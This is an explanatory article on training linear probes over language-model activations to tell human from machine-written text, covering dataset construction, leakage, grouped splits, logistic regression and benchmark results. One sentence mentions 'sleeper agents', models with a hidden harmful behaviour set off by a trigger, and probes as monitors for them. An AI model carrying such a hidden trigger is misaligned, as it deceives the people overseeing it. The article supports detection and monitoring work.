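# Probing language models for who or what wrote a text, and checking what the probe reads

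## What a source probe is and what it can claim

A source probe is a small classifier that predicts where a text came from, using the numbers a language model computes as it processes the text. The probe's target, called the source label, depends on the labels in its training data. It may be whether a person or a machine wrote the text, which language model produced it, or which person wrote it. Some researchers build source probes as detectors for student essays, peer reviews or web pages. Others use them to learn what a language model represents about the texts it processes. Both groups tend to report the probe's accuracy, which is much better evidence that the probe works as a detector than that it shows what the model represents.

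### From a text to a score

A tokenizer cuts a sentence such as "The museum opens at nine, but the queue starts earlier" into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The language model then turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list has 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B, the open Meta model that Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) probe for signs of machine writing in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. The lists then pass through the model's 32 layers. At every layer, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small network processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so earlier information can persist to later layers (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research).

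The list of numbers at one token after one layer is called an activation. If the museum sentence makes twelve tokens, Llama-3-8B computes 384 activations for it. A token's activation in models of this kind can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Quaremba and colleagues therefore use the last token's activation at every layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a score, where a high score means "machine".

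The model normally uses its final activation to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, but the probe doesn't use those probabilities. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the language model frozen. The frozen model is the reader model, and the model that wrote a machine-written text is that text's generator.

The model that reads a text is usually not the one that wrote it. A probe needs access to activations, which only open models give, while the texts people want to detect often come from closed or unknown models. Human texts have no generating model. In the tests by Quaremba and colleagues, Llama-3-8B reads texts written by GPT-4 and by models from Cohere and Mistral. The reader model computes its activations afterwards, from the words alone, so they don't record how the text was written.

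This puts a ceiling on what any probe can find. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, invoke a result called the data processing inequality. Write S for the source, X for the text and H for the activation that the reader model computes from X. Then

I(S; H) ≤ I(S; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another. No layer adds information about the source that the text lacked. What a layer can do is put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code: the code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph warns a person in time.

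### Why a text predictor would represent the writer

Nobody tells a language model during pretraining who wrote what. Its task is to predict the next token, and an estimate of the writer helps with that task because writers continue the same words differently. If s runs over possible sources, the best forecast is a weighted mixture:

p(next token | text) = Σₛ p(s | text) · p(next token | text, s).

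Suppose a text is equally likely to come from either of two writers, one who uses "whilst" once in 1,000 words and another who uses it once in 10,000. A single "whilst" makes the odds ten to one in favour of the first writer, and a good predictor should then give more weight to that writer's habits when predicting the words that follow.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 articles had a single author and listed ten propositions. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on the articles without author labels. A linear classifier then recovered the author type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy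 on new articles, compared with about a third for guessing. Andreas acknowledges that real models do not infer their authors so cleanly.

In theory, a good predictor has to keep track of the probability of each hidden state of the process that generates its data, given the tokens so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on sequences from small random processes with known hidden states, so they could calculate these probabilities exactly. A linear map from the transformer's activations recovered them, but not when the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the sequences. An author is a simple case of a hidden state, one that stays the same for the whole document.

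One of their processes matters especially for probing because distinct beliefs about it can lead to the same next-token forecast, so a model could merge those beliefs without immediately predicting any worse. The transformer kept them apart. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token forecasts (R² of 0.31). However, this pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers, and the final layer alone no longer showed it. Source information could likewise be present in the middle layers of a reader model and missing from the last. These were tiny models on synthetic sequences, though, so applying the findings to Llama-3-8B reading a news article is an extrapolation.

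Most evidence from full-size models comes from asking them who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and a plain prompt, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also named the human writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but of fewer than 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown. A smaller trial in Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished snippets of 150 words, but failed with people who had published nothing under their real names.

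So some large closed models compute source information. We can't tell from their answers where inside the model it sits, and outsiders can't probe closed models to find out. Open models did worse in the same study. On whether a human or a machine wrote the prose, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83%, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. A probe might still get more source information out of an open model than a prompt does, because the model doesn't have to put that information into words.

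### Other detectors, and where probes came from

Most detectors of machine text don't use probes. Some use a language model to assign a probability to each token in the text, then combine the probabilities into one score, on the assumption that machine text contains more high-probability tokens. These methods need no labelled examples, but they use only the model's final output. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which modifies activations to make human and machine text easier to separate, builds on studies suggesting that hidden states hold information the final layer does not fully express. The other common approach is to fine-tune all the weights of a classifier such as RoBERTa on labelled texts. The classifier can learn almost any pattern that separates the labels, including accidents of the dataset, and Quaremba and colleagues note that such detectors often do badly on unfamiliar domains and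 need large, varied training sets. A linear probe also needs labels, but for one layer of Llama-3-8B it fits at most 4,097 numbers. This limits what the probe can compute, but it can still rely on a misleading cue that the activation already contains.

Probing predates its use on authorship. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the technique to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio named it a year later. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks, trained the classifiers without changing the networks, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block measured.

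Researchers then probed language models for many properties, and objections accumulated. Belinkov's 2022 review in *Computational Linguistics* collects them and also points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the probed model, that model's training data, the probe's design and the labelled data used for the probe. Changing any of these can change the accuracy, so it never measures the activations alone.

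### Scores, thresholds and errors

Using a probe's score to classify a text as machine-written or human-written requires a threshold. Suppose a probe gives five machine-written texts scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and five human-written texts scores of 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts above it.

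| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 80% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 80% |
| 0.35 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 80% |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows, but a teacher using the probe would see different results in each. If 50 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, the probe at a threshold of 0.50 would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 190 essays that students wrote themselves.

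The AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores above a randomly chosen human one. The ten texts form 25 such pairs. The human text at 0.70 outranks two machine texts and the one at 0.45 outranks one, so 22 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect order gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, and Quaremba and colleagues report it throughout.

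For the same reason, a high AUC can come with a false positive rate too high for practical use. Desai and colleagues want that rate close to zero, because a false accusation does more harm than a missed machine text. Measuring a rate that low requires many human texts. Among 9,687 English human documents, the prompted model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none. The test sets of Quaremba and colleagues have 500 texts each, half of them human, so one false positive makes the rate 0.4%.

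### Three claims behind one figure

If a paper reports 95% accuracy for a source probe, the weakest claim it can make is that the probe sorts the tested texts by source. That claim requires reliable labels, test texts kept out of training, and error rates at the threshold users will apply. This may be enough for someone who only wants a detector, as long as the texts they use it on resemble the test texts. Barez and colleagues defend probes on this ground in the case of "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. They argue that a monitor has to pick up the signal and can do so without explaining the mechanism.

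A stronger reading is that the activations carry information about the source beyond the surface of the text. The data processing inequality rules out information beyond the words themselves, so "surface" here has to mean properties that a simple program could count, such as length, punctuation and formatting. If every machine text in a dataset ended with a full stop and every human text broke off mid-sentence, the last token's activation would differ for that reason alone, and a probe could score almost perfectly without picking up anything about authorship.

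The evidence for this claim comes from comparisons. A classifier that sees only length and punctuation should do clearly worse than the probe, and the probe should keep its accuracy on texts matched for those properties and on new domains and generators. The probe should also do much better on the real labels than on arbitrary ones, a gap called selectivity. A reader model with random weights is another useful baseline, because even random layers can help a classifier. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Each comparison rules out one rival explanation, so confidence in the claim grows gradually.

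The strongest claim is that the reader model uses the information. Probe accuracy can't establish this, because the probe is a separately trained classifier and its success does not show whether the model's later layers use the information. Belinkov counts this as a main limitation of the method. Testing the claim requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation, for instance by removing the component that the probe relies on, and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. Andreas intervened in his encyclopedia experiment by setting the network's initial state to the average state for type A articles, and the network then wrote type A propositions 89% of the time.

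Results from larger language models have been less clear. Belinkov describes one study in which using a probe to adjust activations improved a model's subject-verb agreement, and another in which removing properties that probes could easily read did not necessarily harm the model's word predictions much. Even a null result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. With source probes, the researcher also has to specify which output should change. A reader model might use its estimate of the writer when it continues a text but not when it summarises one, so an experiment on summaries alone could miss that use.

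## Choosing and splitting the labelled texts

If the texts labelled "machine" and "human" also differ in topic or age, a probe can classify them by topic or age instead of source. If the test texts are near-copies of the training texts, the test score won't reveal this mistake. The builder therefore has to choose and split the texts carefully before computing any activations.

### What counts as machine-written

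A model can write a whole article from a title, continue a paragraph that a person began, summarise a person's report or polish a person's draft. A polished draft may keep most of its author's words, yet some datasets label it "machine". *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for a contest at the COLING 2025 conference, in which 36 teams tried to tell human-written from machine-written English. One of the contest's evaluation sets applies the label "machine" to texts a model wrote outright, human texts a model polished, and machine texts a model reworked to sound human.

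TSM-Bench, a benchmark of Wikipedia editing tasks, separates such cases, and results from Quaremba and colleagues suggest that the definition matters. Their probe, which averages its scores over all layers of Llama-3-8B, reached an AUC of 0.98 on summaries and 0.97 on opening paragraphs. It reached 0.94 on paragraph extensions, which mix human and machine text, and 0.90 on style transfer, where the texts are shorter and the model makes only minor edits.

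Edited texts can also have their own label. Quaremba and colleagues sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The F1 score, which reflects both missed and wrongly included texts, was 0.99 for generated texts but only 0.81 for human and 0.75 for edited ones. Nearly all the confusion was therefore between human and edited texts, where people are also most likely to disagree about the right label. For example, a school that allows grammar tools should probably label polished drafts "human".

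The prompt and the generator's settings can also affect detection. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than six million texts that varies how the generators chose their words. A repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words, cut the accuracy of existing detectors by up to 38 points. In the multilingual half of the COLING contest, the organisers wrote some prompts to suppress give-aways that human annotators had noticed. The second-ranked team scored 76% on texts from those prompts and 84% on texts from ordinary ones, although several teams did better on texts from the special prompts. It's worth storing the prompt and settings with every machine text, so that the builder can later check whether the probe works for only some prompts or settings.

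Some machine texts need cleaning or removal. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the contest data using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. One classifier's top feature responded to stock phrases chatbots use to decline personal questions, such as "As an AI language model". A text containing that phrase can be classified without a probe. RAID's builders revised their prompts to reduce such commentary, discarded failed outputs and cut the prompts out of the finished texts.

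### Pairing human and machine texts

RAID matches human and machine texts by title. It samples about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains, including news, recipes and poetry, and puts each title into a short request such as "Write a recipe for [title]". This removes most differences in subject, but the two texts can still differ in how much real detail they contain. For example, the person who wrote a scientific abstract knew the study's results, while the model was given only the title.

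Human and model texts are more comparable when both answer the same question, as in HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. The register still differs, because a Reddit user replies casually and ChatGPT replies like an assistant. Texts match most closely when they share a source document. If a person and a model summarise the same report, both summaries should contain much the same facts. If a model polishes a human draft, even most of the wording may match, and the two versions differ only by the model's edits.

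When the human and machine texts are not paired, many more of their other properties correlate with the label. In the COLING evaluation set with the polished texts, all 13,371 human texts come from RAID and all 19,186 machine texts come from another collection, LLM-DetectAIve. A classifier that recognised only the collection would score 100%, so the set would be useless for training a source probe. Using it as a test set is less of a problem, but the score may still depend on differences between the collections that are unrelated to who wrote the texts.

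The contest's main training set is a milder case. Its student essays are 95% machine-written, its Reddit answers from HC3 are 75% human, and four small sources contain no machine texts. Guessing each source's more common label would be right 67.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% for always guessing "machine". The uneven mix of sources can therefore explain only a little of the 96.2% accuracy that the organisers' own detector reached on texts from the same sources. But a probe can still pick up on differences between sources. When Dugan, McDougall and colleagues built a classifier on an unmodified reader model, its top features on this dataset included HTML attributes and software licence text.

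Date is harder to match. Texts written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are almost certainly human, but using only those makes every human text older than every machine text from a recent model. Newer human texts close the gap, but a chatbot may have helped write some of them. Wang and colleagues warn that pretrained models may have been trained on some of the contest's test texts. Old human texts from the web are much more likely to be in the reader model's training data than machine texts made for a new benchmark, and a probe could pick up that difference. A builder can check for this by testing the probe on human texts that appeared after the reader model's training data ends.

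The choice of human writers matters too. The organisers' detector scored 92.2% on peer reviews in the final test but 63.4% on essays from IELTS, an English test for non-native speakers. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to training on essays by native speakers. They may be right, but the machine texts tested alongside the IELTS essays also came from different generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human writers.

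### How test texts leak into training

Leakage happens when training gives the probe information about particular test texts that it would not have about new ones. The simplest case is a test text that also appears in the training data. The COLING organisers merged three datasets (HC3, M4GT and MAGE), removed repeated texts and split the rest at random, 70% for training and 30% for development. Near-copies can survive the removal of repeated texts, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how many there were. Some are to be expected because HC3 and MAGE both take human answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The organisers' detector scored 96.2% on the development texts and 74.9% on the final test. Leakage may account for part of that drop, but the final test also included new domains and generators, and the effects can't be separated using these two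 scores alone.

A random split is also a problem when the dataset has several generations from one prompt. RAID contains 34 machine texts for each human text, because the six open models wrote four versions each and the five closed models wrote two. It also includes 11 altered copies of every text, for instance with misspellings or look-alike letters. Each title therefore accounts for 35 × 12 = 420 texts, which a random split scatters across the training and test sets.

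A random split can make a probe look better or worse than it is, because memorising topics doesn't always raise the score. If a probe memorises that texts about one soup are usually "machine", that helps it with a machine-written test text about the soup but produces a false positive on the human recipe. With only one human and one machine text per title, memorising topics would always lower the score, because the text left in training has the opposite label from the one in the test.

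Reused human texts are more likely to make the probe look more accurate than it is. Suppose a builder trains on human texts and GPT-4 texts, then tests on Mistral texts and the same human texts. The machine texts are new, but the probe was trained on every human text with its correct label, so the measured false positive rate will probably be too low. Even if the human texts were not used in training, testing the same ones alongside texts from each of four generators measures the false positive rate only once.

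Drawing small samples from a large benchmark reduces the overlap in titles. For each RAID generator, Quaremba and colleagues drew 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts at random, and they don't mention grouping them by title. If every title was equally likely to be drawn, about one test text in ten shared a title with a training text. That overlap is too small to explain AUCs of 0.97 and above.

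Preprocessing can leak information too. Quaremba and colleagues compress each activation to 100 numbers with PCA, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They correctly fit it on training texts only. But when they tested how few labelled texts a probe needs, they trained probes on as few as ten texts while still fitting the PCA on the full training set, so the probes benefited from many more texts than ten. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment without PCA, so the leak made little difference in this case.

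The same caution applies to scaling the activations, choosing a layer and setting a threshold. In RAID, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of the benchmark's human texts. This allows a fair comparison between detectors but doesn't guarantee a 5% false positive rate on other human texts.

### A grouped split with 400 prompts

Suppose a dataset has 400 prompts, each with one human text and one text from each of four generators, which makes 2,000 texts. If the builder randomly assigns 70% of the texts to training, almost every test text will share a prompt with at least one training text, because the chance that none of the other four texts from its prompt is in training is about 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

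A grouped split assigns whole prompts instead of single texts:

| | Prompts | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 280 | 280 | 1,120 |
| Validation | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Test | 60 | 60 | 240 |

The builder fits the PCA and the probe's weights on the training texts, chooses the layer and threshold on the validation texts, and uses the test texts once, at the end.

Grouping texts by prompt is sometimes not enough, because two prompts may come from the same Wikipedia article, or several people may have reviewed the same paper. A safe procedure is to link any two texts that share a prompt or source document, or that are near-copies (sharing, say, half of their five-word sequences), and keep every chain of linked texts on one side of the split. In RAID, grouping by the original document is better than searching for similar wording, because the search would miss many copies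 whose letters have been replaced with look-alikes.

In this example 80% of the texts are machine-written, so a probe that always answered "machine" would be 80% accurate. One way to restore the balance in training is to keep a single machine text per prompt, taking each generator for 70 of the 280 prompts. That gives 280 texts of each kind but throws away 840 machine texts. The alternative is to keep everything and weight each text's contribution to the training loss by

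w = N / (2 · N_c),

where N is the number of training texts and N_c is the number with that text's label. Human texts get a weight of 1,400 / 560 = 2.5 and machine texts get 1,400 / 2,240 = 0.625, so each label has a total weight of 700. Making four copies of each human text would balance the labels just as well, but only after the split, since copies made before a random split could land on both sides.

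The COLING results seem to include a case of class imbalance misleading people. On MixSet, one part of the final test, the winning team scored 48.0% and the last-placed team scored 82.3%, which Wang and colleagues call surprising. But 82.8% of the MixSet texts are machine-written. On the IELTS essays, 53.9% of which are machine-written, the last-placed team scored 54.0%. A detector that called nearly everything "machine" would score about the same on both.

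AUC and the false positive rate don't depend on the class ratio, so the test set can keep all its machine texts. The main limit is that it has only 60 human texts. Even if the probe flags none of them, the true false positive rate could be nearly 5% at the 95% confidence level. The five texts from the same prompt are not independent, so anyone who estimates the uncertainty by resampling should resample prompts rather than individual texts.

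### What the main datasets contain

The English part of the COLING dataset has 979,023 texts. The COLING figures below for HC3, M4GT and MAGE cover the English texts left after the organisers removed duplicates. The RAID figures exclude the altered copies.

| Dataset | Human texts | Machine texts | Generators | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 55,995 | 26,588 | 1 | Answers on finance, medicine and other subjects |
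| M4GT | 124,002 | 258,348 | 14 | arXiv, essays, peer reviews, Reddit, WikiHow, Wikipedia |
| MAGE | 147,253 | 260,339 | 27 | 14 sources, including news and Yelp reviews |
| COLING dev-test | 13,371 | 19,186 | 5 | Unpaired texts from RAID and LLM-DetectAIve |
| COLING final test | 34,675 | 39,266 | 1 to 7 per source | Essays, peer reviews, news, email and others |
| RAID | 14,971 | 509,014 | 11 | Eight domains, paired by title |

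RAID pairs every human text with every generator by design. In some domains, M4GT has so few human texts that reusing them across generators is hard to avoid. For example, it has 3,157 human essays and 58,363 machine ones, so giving each of the 14 generators a separate set of human essays would leave about 225 per generator.

The peer-review benchmark PRDB contains 106,413 human reviews from 2016 to 2024 for NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences, along with paired machine reviews. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, then tested them on held-out human reviews and reviews by five generators. Every classifier was nearly perfect on the generator it had trained on, including one that used only counts of features such as punctuation marks and parts of speech. They take this as a sign of confounds in the dataset, and formatting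 is a likely one. Neither pairing reviews nor holding some out protects against a cue present throughout the dataset.

Quaremba and colleagues also took four subsets from each of three benchmarks that vary other things. DetectRL covers arXiv, Reddit, Yelp and news, and mixes several generators with attacks such as paraphrasing. MultiSocial has social media posts in 22 languages from five platforms. The English part of TSM-Bench has texts by six generators for each of its four Wikipedia tasks. Anyone who splits these benchmarks similarly should first count how many human texts, or versions of the same human text, appear in more than one subset.

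Most of the generators are now old. RAID's range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4 and other models from 2023. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) report in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* that those in the COLING data range from mT5 and OPT to GPT-4o and Llama 3. They found that features that worked across many generators did worse than chance on texts from two older model families, Flan and T0. Giving texts from all these models the same "machine" label may therefore teach a probe a compromise that suits no current model particularly well.

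A recent paper may use older generators. PRDB's paper dates from 2026, but the five models in its evaluation data all came out in 2024. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) introduces a benchmark with seven models, four domain datasets and six prompting strategies, which lets researchers study a change of prompt separately from a change of model. Anyone who needs texts from a particular current model can also generate them from an existing benchmark's prompts. RAID suits this well because its prompts need only a title, and each new text can join the group its title already belongs to.

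## Training a linear probe for human and machine text

After splitting the texts, the builder runs the reader model on each one and saves the activations. The builder then chooses tokens and layers, rescales or compresses the activations, fits the probe's weights and scores new texts. None of this takes much computing. Quaremba and colleagues typically needed one to three minutes per probe on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, including the time to run the reader model.

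### Choosing tokens and layers

A text of 300 tokens has 300 activations at every layer, but a linear probe needs a single vector. The builder can use the last token's activation or average over all tokens. The last token's activation can draw on the whole text, but it also depends on the token itself, which is often a full stop. Averaging reduces the influence of any one token but includes early tokens, whose activations are based on little text. In *RepreGuard* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on human and machine texts and found them similar over roughly the first 20 tokens, with clear differences only after that.

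A third option is to learn how much each token should count:

αₜ = exp(u · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(u · hₛ), h = Σₜ αₜhₜ.

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and training adjusts the vector u along with the probe's weights. Tokens whose activations align with u count for more. Adding u roughly doubles the number of values to learn and makes the probe as a whole nonlinear. Quaremba and colleagues suggest this approach for future work.

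They compared using the last token with using the mean over tokens on TSM-Bench, the set of Wikipedia editing tasks. Using the mean lowered the AUC by about 0.02 on opening paragraphs and summaries, 0.085 on style transfer and 0.155 on paragraph extension. The drop is probably largest on paragraph extension because the machine only continues a human paragraph, so the mean includes many human tokens, while the last token is machine-written.

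Across the benchmarks, AUC rose steeply over about the first five layers of Llama-3-8B and then stayed fairly level, so the choice of layer matters most near the bottom of the network. On TSM-Bench, a probe on only the first layer reached an AUC of just 0.54 to 0.63. A first-layer activation mostly reflects the token itself, so this result also suggests that the identity of the final token is a weak clue to whether a human or a machine wrote the text on these tasks. Using only the last layer lowered AUC by 0.04 to 0.08 compared with using all layers.

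A middle layer is therefore a sensible default for a single probe. Quaremba and colleagues avoid choosing a layer in two ways. For their averaged probe, they train one probe on each of the 32 layers and average the scores. For their joined probe, they concatenate the activations of all layers and fit one set of weights to the result.

On TSM-Bench, replacing Llama-3-8B with Qwen-8B as the reader model raised the averaged probe's AUC by 0.010 to 0.031, while using Qwen-0.6B lowered it by at most 0.036. Someone building a probe with limited hardware can therefore start with a small reader model.

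### Rescaling and compressing

Some coordinates of an activation vary much more than others. A fitting procedure that penalises large weights then puts the coordinates that vary little at a disadvantage, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. Standardising removes this problem by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training texts.

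Quaremba and colleagues instead use PCA, with 100 components per layer. This saves memory and reduces the joined probe's inputs from 131,072 to 3,200. But PCA ignores the labels, so the directions it keeps may not be the ones that separate human from machine text. With only ten components, the averaged probe lost 0.05 to 0.12 on TSM-Bench. Anyone with enough memory can skip PCA, since without it the averaged probe gained 0.007 to 0.016 on TSM-Bench and changed by at most 0.006 in either direction on the other 12 subsets.

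### Fitting the weights

Write h for the activation after these steps, w for the weights and b for a constant. Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability that the text is machine-written:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With yᵢ = 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one, training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖².

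The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Its strength is λ. The slope of the whole expression with respect to w shows what training does:

(1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢ + 2λw.

Training moves w against this slope. If the probe gives a machine text a probability of 0.3, then pᵢ − yᵢ is −0.7, and the update adds a little of that text's activation to w. For a human text with the same probability, the update subtracts a little of its activation. The penalty shrinks w at every step. Without it, the weights would grow forever whenever some w separates the training texts perfectly, and such a w is easy to find when an activation has more entries than there are texts.

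Quaremba and colleagues use the scikit-learn library, where the setting C is the inverse of the penalty, so that λ = 1/(2CN). They use C = 1 and N = 1,500 texts, so λ is about 0.0003. Varying C from 0.01 to 10 changed the averaged probe's AUCs by at most 0.002, so C needs little tuning.

To score a text, they divide w by its length to get a unit vector v, the probe direction, and compute h · v. Leaving out b shifts all scores equally and doesn't affect the AUC. For the averaged probe,

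score = (1/L) Σₗ h⁽ˡ⁾ · v⁽ˡ⁾,

where l runs over the L layers. Activations usually grow as successive layers add to them, so later layers probably count for more in this average than the formula suggests.

A simpler way to get a direction, which needs no training, is to subtract the mean of the human activations, μ₀, from the mean of the machine activations, μ₁. This difference of means works best when both groups scatter equally in all directions. When they share some other pattern of scatter, described by a covariance matrix Σ, the better direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). But with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from 1,500 texts. Logistic regression can account for the scatter without estimating Σ.

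### A projection by hand

Suppose activations have only two entries, and a text's topic pushes both up or down together. Three human and three machine texts might look like this:

| Text | Activation | Score along difference of means | Score along (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.71 |
| Human B | (2, 3) | 2 | −0.71 |
| Human C | (4, 5) | 4 | −0.71 |
| Machine D | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.71 |
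| Machine E | (4, 3) | 4 | 0.71 |
| Machine F | (6, 5) | 6 | 0.71 |

The human mean is (2, 3) and the machine mean is (4, 3). Their difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) as a unit vector, so the score is the first entry. The groups overlap on this score, and the AUC is 0.78 if ties count as half. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the effect of topic and separates the groups completely. Logistic regression with a weak penalty moves towards this direction, (1, -1), because doing so lowers the loss.

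A new human text with activation (5, 6) scores 5 along the difference of means. This is above the midpoint of 3 between the two means, so the probe wrongly classifies the text as machine-written. Along the other direction, the text scores (5 × 1 + 6 × −1)/√2 = −0.71, which correctly classifies it as human-written.

### Results on familiar data

Quaremba and colleagues trained both probes separately on each of 16 subsets, four from each of four benchmarks, and compared them with 16 other detectors. Half of these used no training labels of their own. On DetectRL the averaged probe had an AUC of 1.000 on all four subsets, but RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the same texts, did practically as well. The other benchmarks left more room for differences:

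| Subset | Averaged probe | Joined probe | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSocial, English | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MultiSocial, German | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.902 |
| MultiSocial, Russian | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.881 |
| MultiSocial, Chinese | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.915 |
| RAID, Cohere | 0.971 | 0.965 | 0.940 |
| RAID, GPT-4 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.967 |
| RAID, Llama | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| RAID, Mistral | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.981 |
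| TSM-Bench, opening paragraph | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.936 |
| TSM-Bench, paragraph extension | 0.942 | 0.920 | 0.754 |
| TSM-Bench, summary | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.933 |
| TSM-Bench, style transfer | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.792 |

With 250 human and 250 machine test texts, an AUC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01. The English result is therefore no evidence that the probe is better. The gap of 0.19 on paragraph extension is far too large to be due to chance.

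RoBERTa was the strongest alternative on nine of these 12 subsets, including all four from TSM-Bench, but its limited training favours the probes in this comparison. Quaremba and colleagues fine-tuned it for two passes over 1,500 texts in batches of 32, which makes only 94 updates to a whole network. A larger training set might narrow the gap. The results show that the probe is the better choice for someone with 1,500 labelled texts and access to an open 8-billion-parameter model. They don't show that a probe beats fine-tuning of the same model, because RoBERTa-base is much smaller than Llama-3-8B.

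A test of text length on the ArXiv part of DetectRL is a reason to be careful with the perfect scores. With texts of only 25 characters, the averaged probe still had an AUC of 0.85, and by 125 characters it had reached 0.97. Twenty-five characters is only four or five words, which probably reveal little about a writer's style. Stock openings or formatting in the machine-written abstracts seem a more likely explanation for the high score.

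Quaremba and colleagues also tried non-linear probes, small neural networks of increasing complexity, on a middle layer. The more complex probes performed worse on both familiar and new data. The researchers take this as support for a mostly linear boundary between human and machine text. The result is good support for using a linear probe but weaker evidence about the boundary itself, because a non-linear probe can also approximate a linear boundary. Overfitting is a plausible cause of its worse performance on new texts. With many more training texts, a curved boundary might help.

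### How few texts are enough

Quaremba and colleagues tested how much labelled data the probes need by training them on growing samples from one subset of each benchmark. They report that AUC came close to its peak with 10 to 100 texts. But the percentages they give, 3.3% to 6.7% of the training set, correspond to 50 to 100 texts, so it is safer to plan for that many than for ten. The probes' results also varied less from sample to sample than those of RoBERTa or RepreGuard.

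The principal components in these runs came from the full training set, as they could for someone with many unlabelled texts and a few labelled ones. The results were nearly identical without PCA. A signal that a probe can learn from 50 texts must be strong and simple, but it could still be a formatting quirk.

### Scores for edited text

The probes were trained on texts with only two labels, but their scores also vary with how heavily a model has edited a human text. Quaremba and colleagues tested this on APT-Eval, a collection of human texts that language models polished to different degrees. They drew 200 texts from each of four levels of editing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and compared each text's score with three measures of change from the original: similarity in meaning, the number of character edits and the share of words that differ.

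The averaged probe's scores correlated strongly with all three measures, so more heavily edited texts tended to get more machine-like scores. The joined probe's correlations were only moderate. The pattern was the same on a second collection, EditLens, but the difference between the two probes' correlations was smaller. Quaremba and colleagues conclude that the probe direction represents a continuous scale of "machineness".

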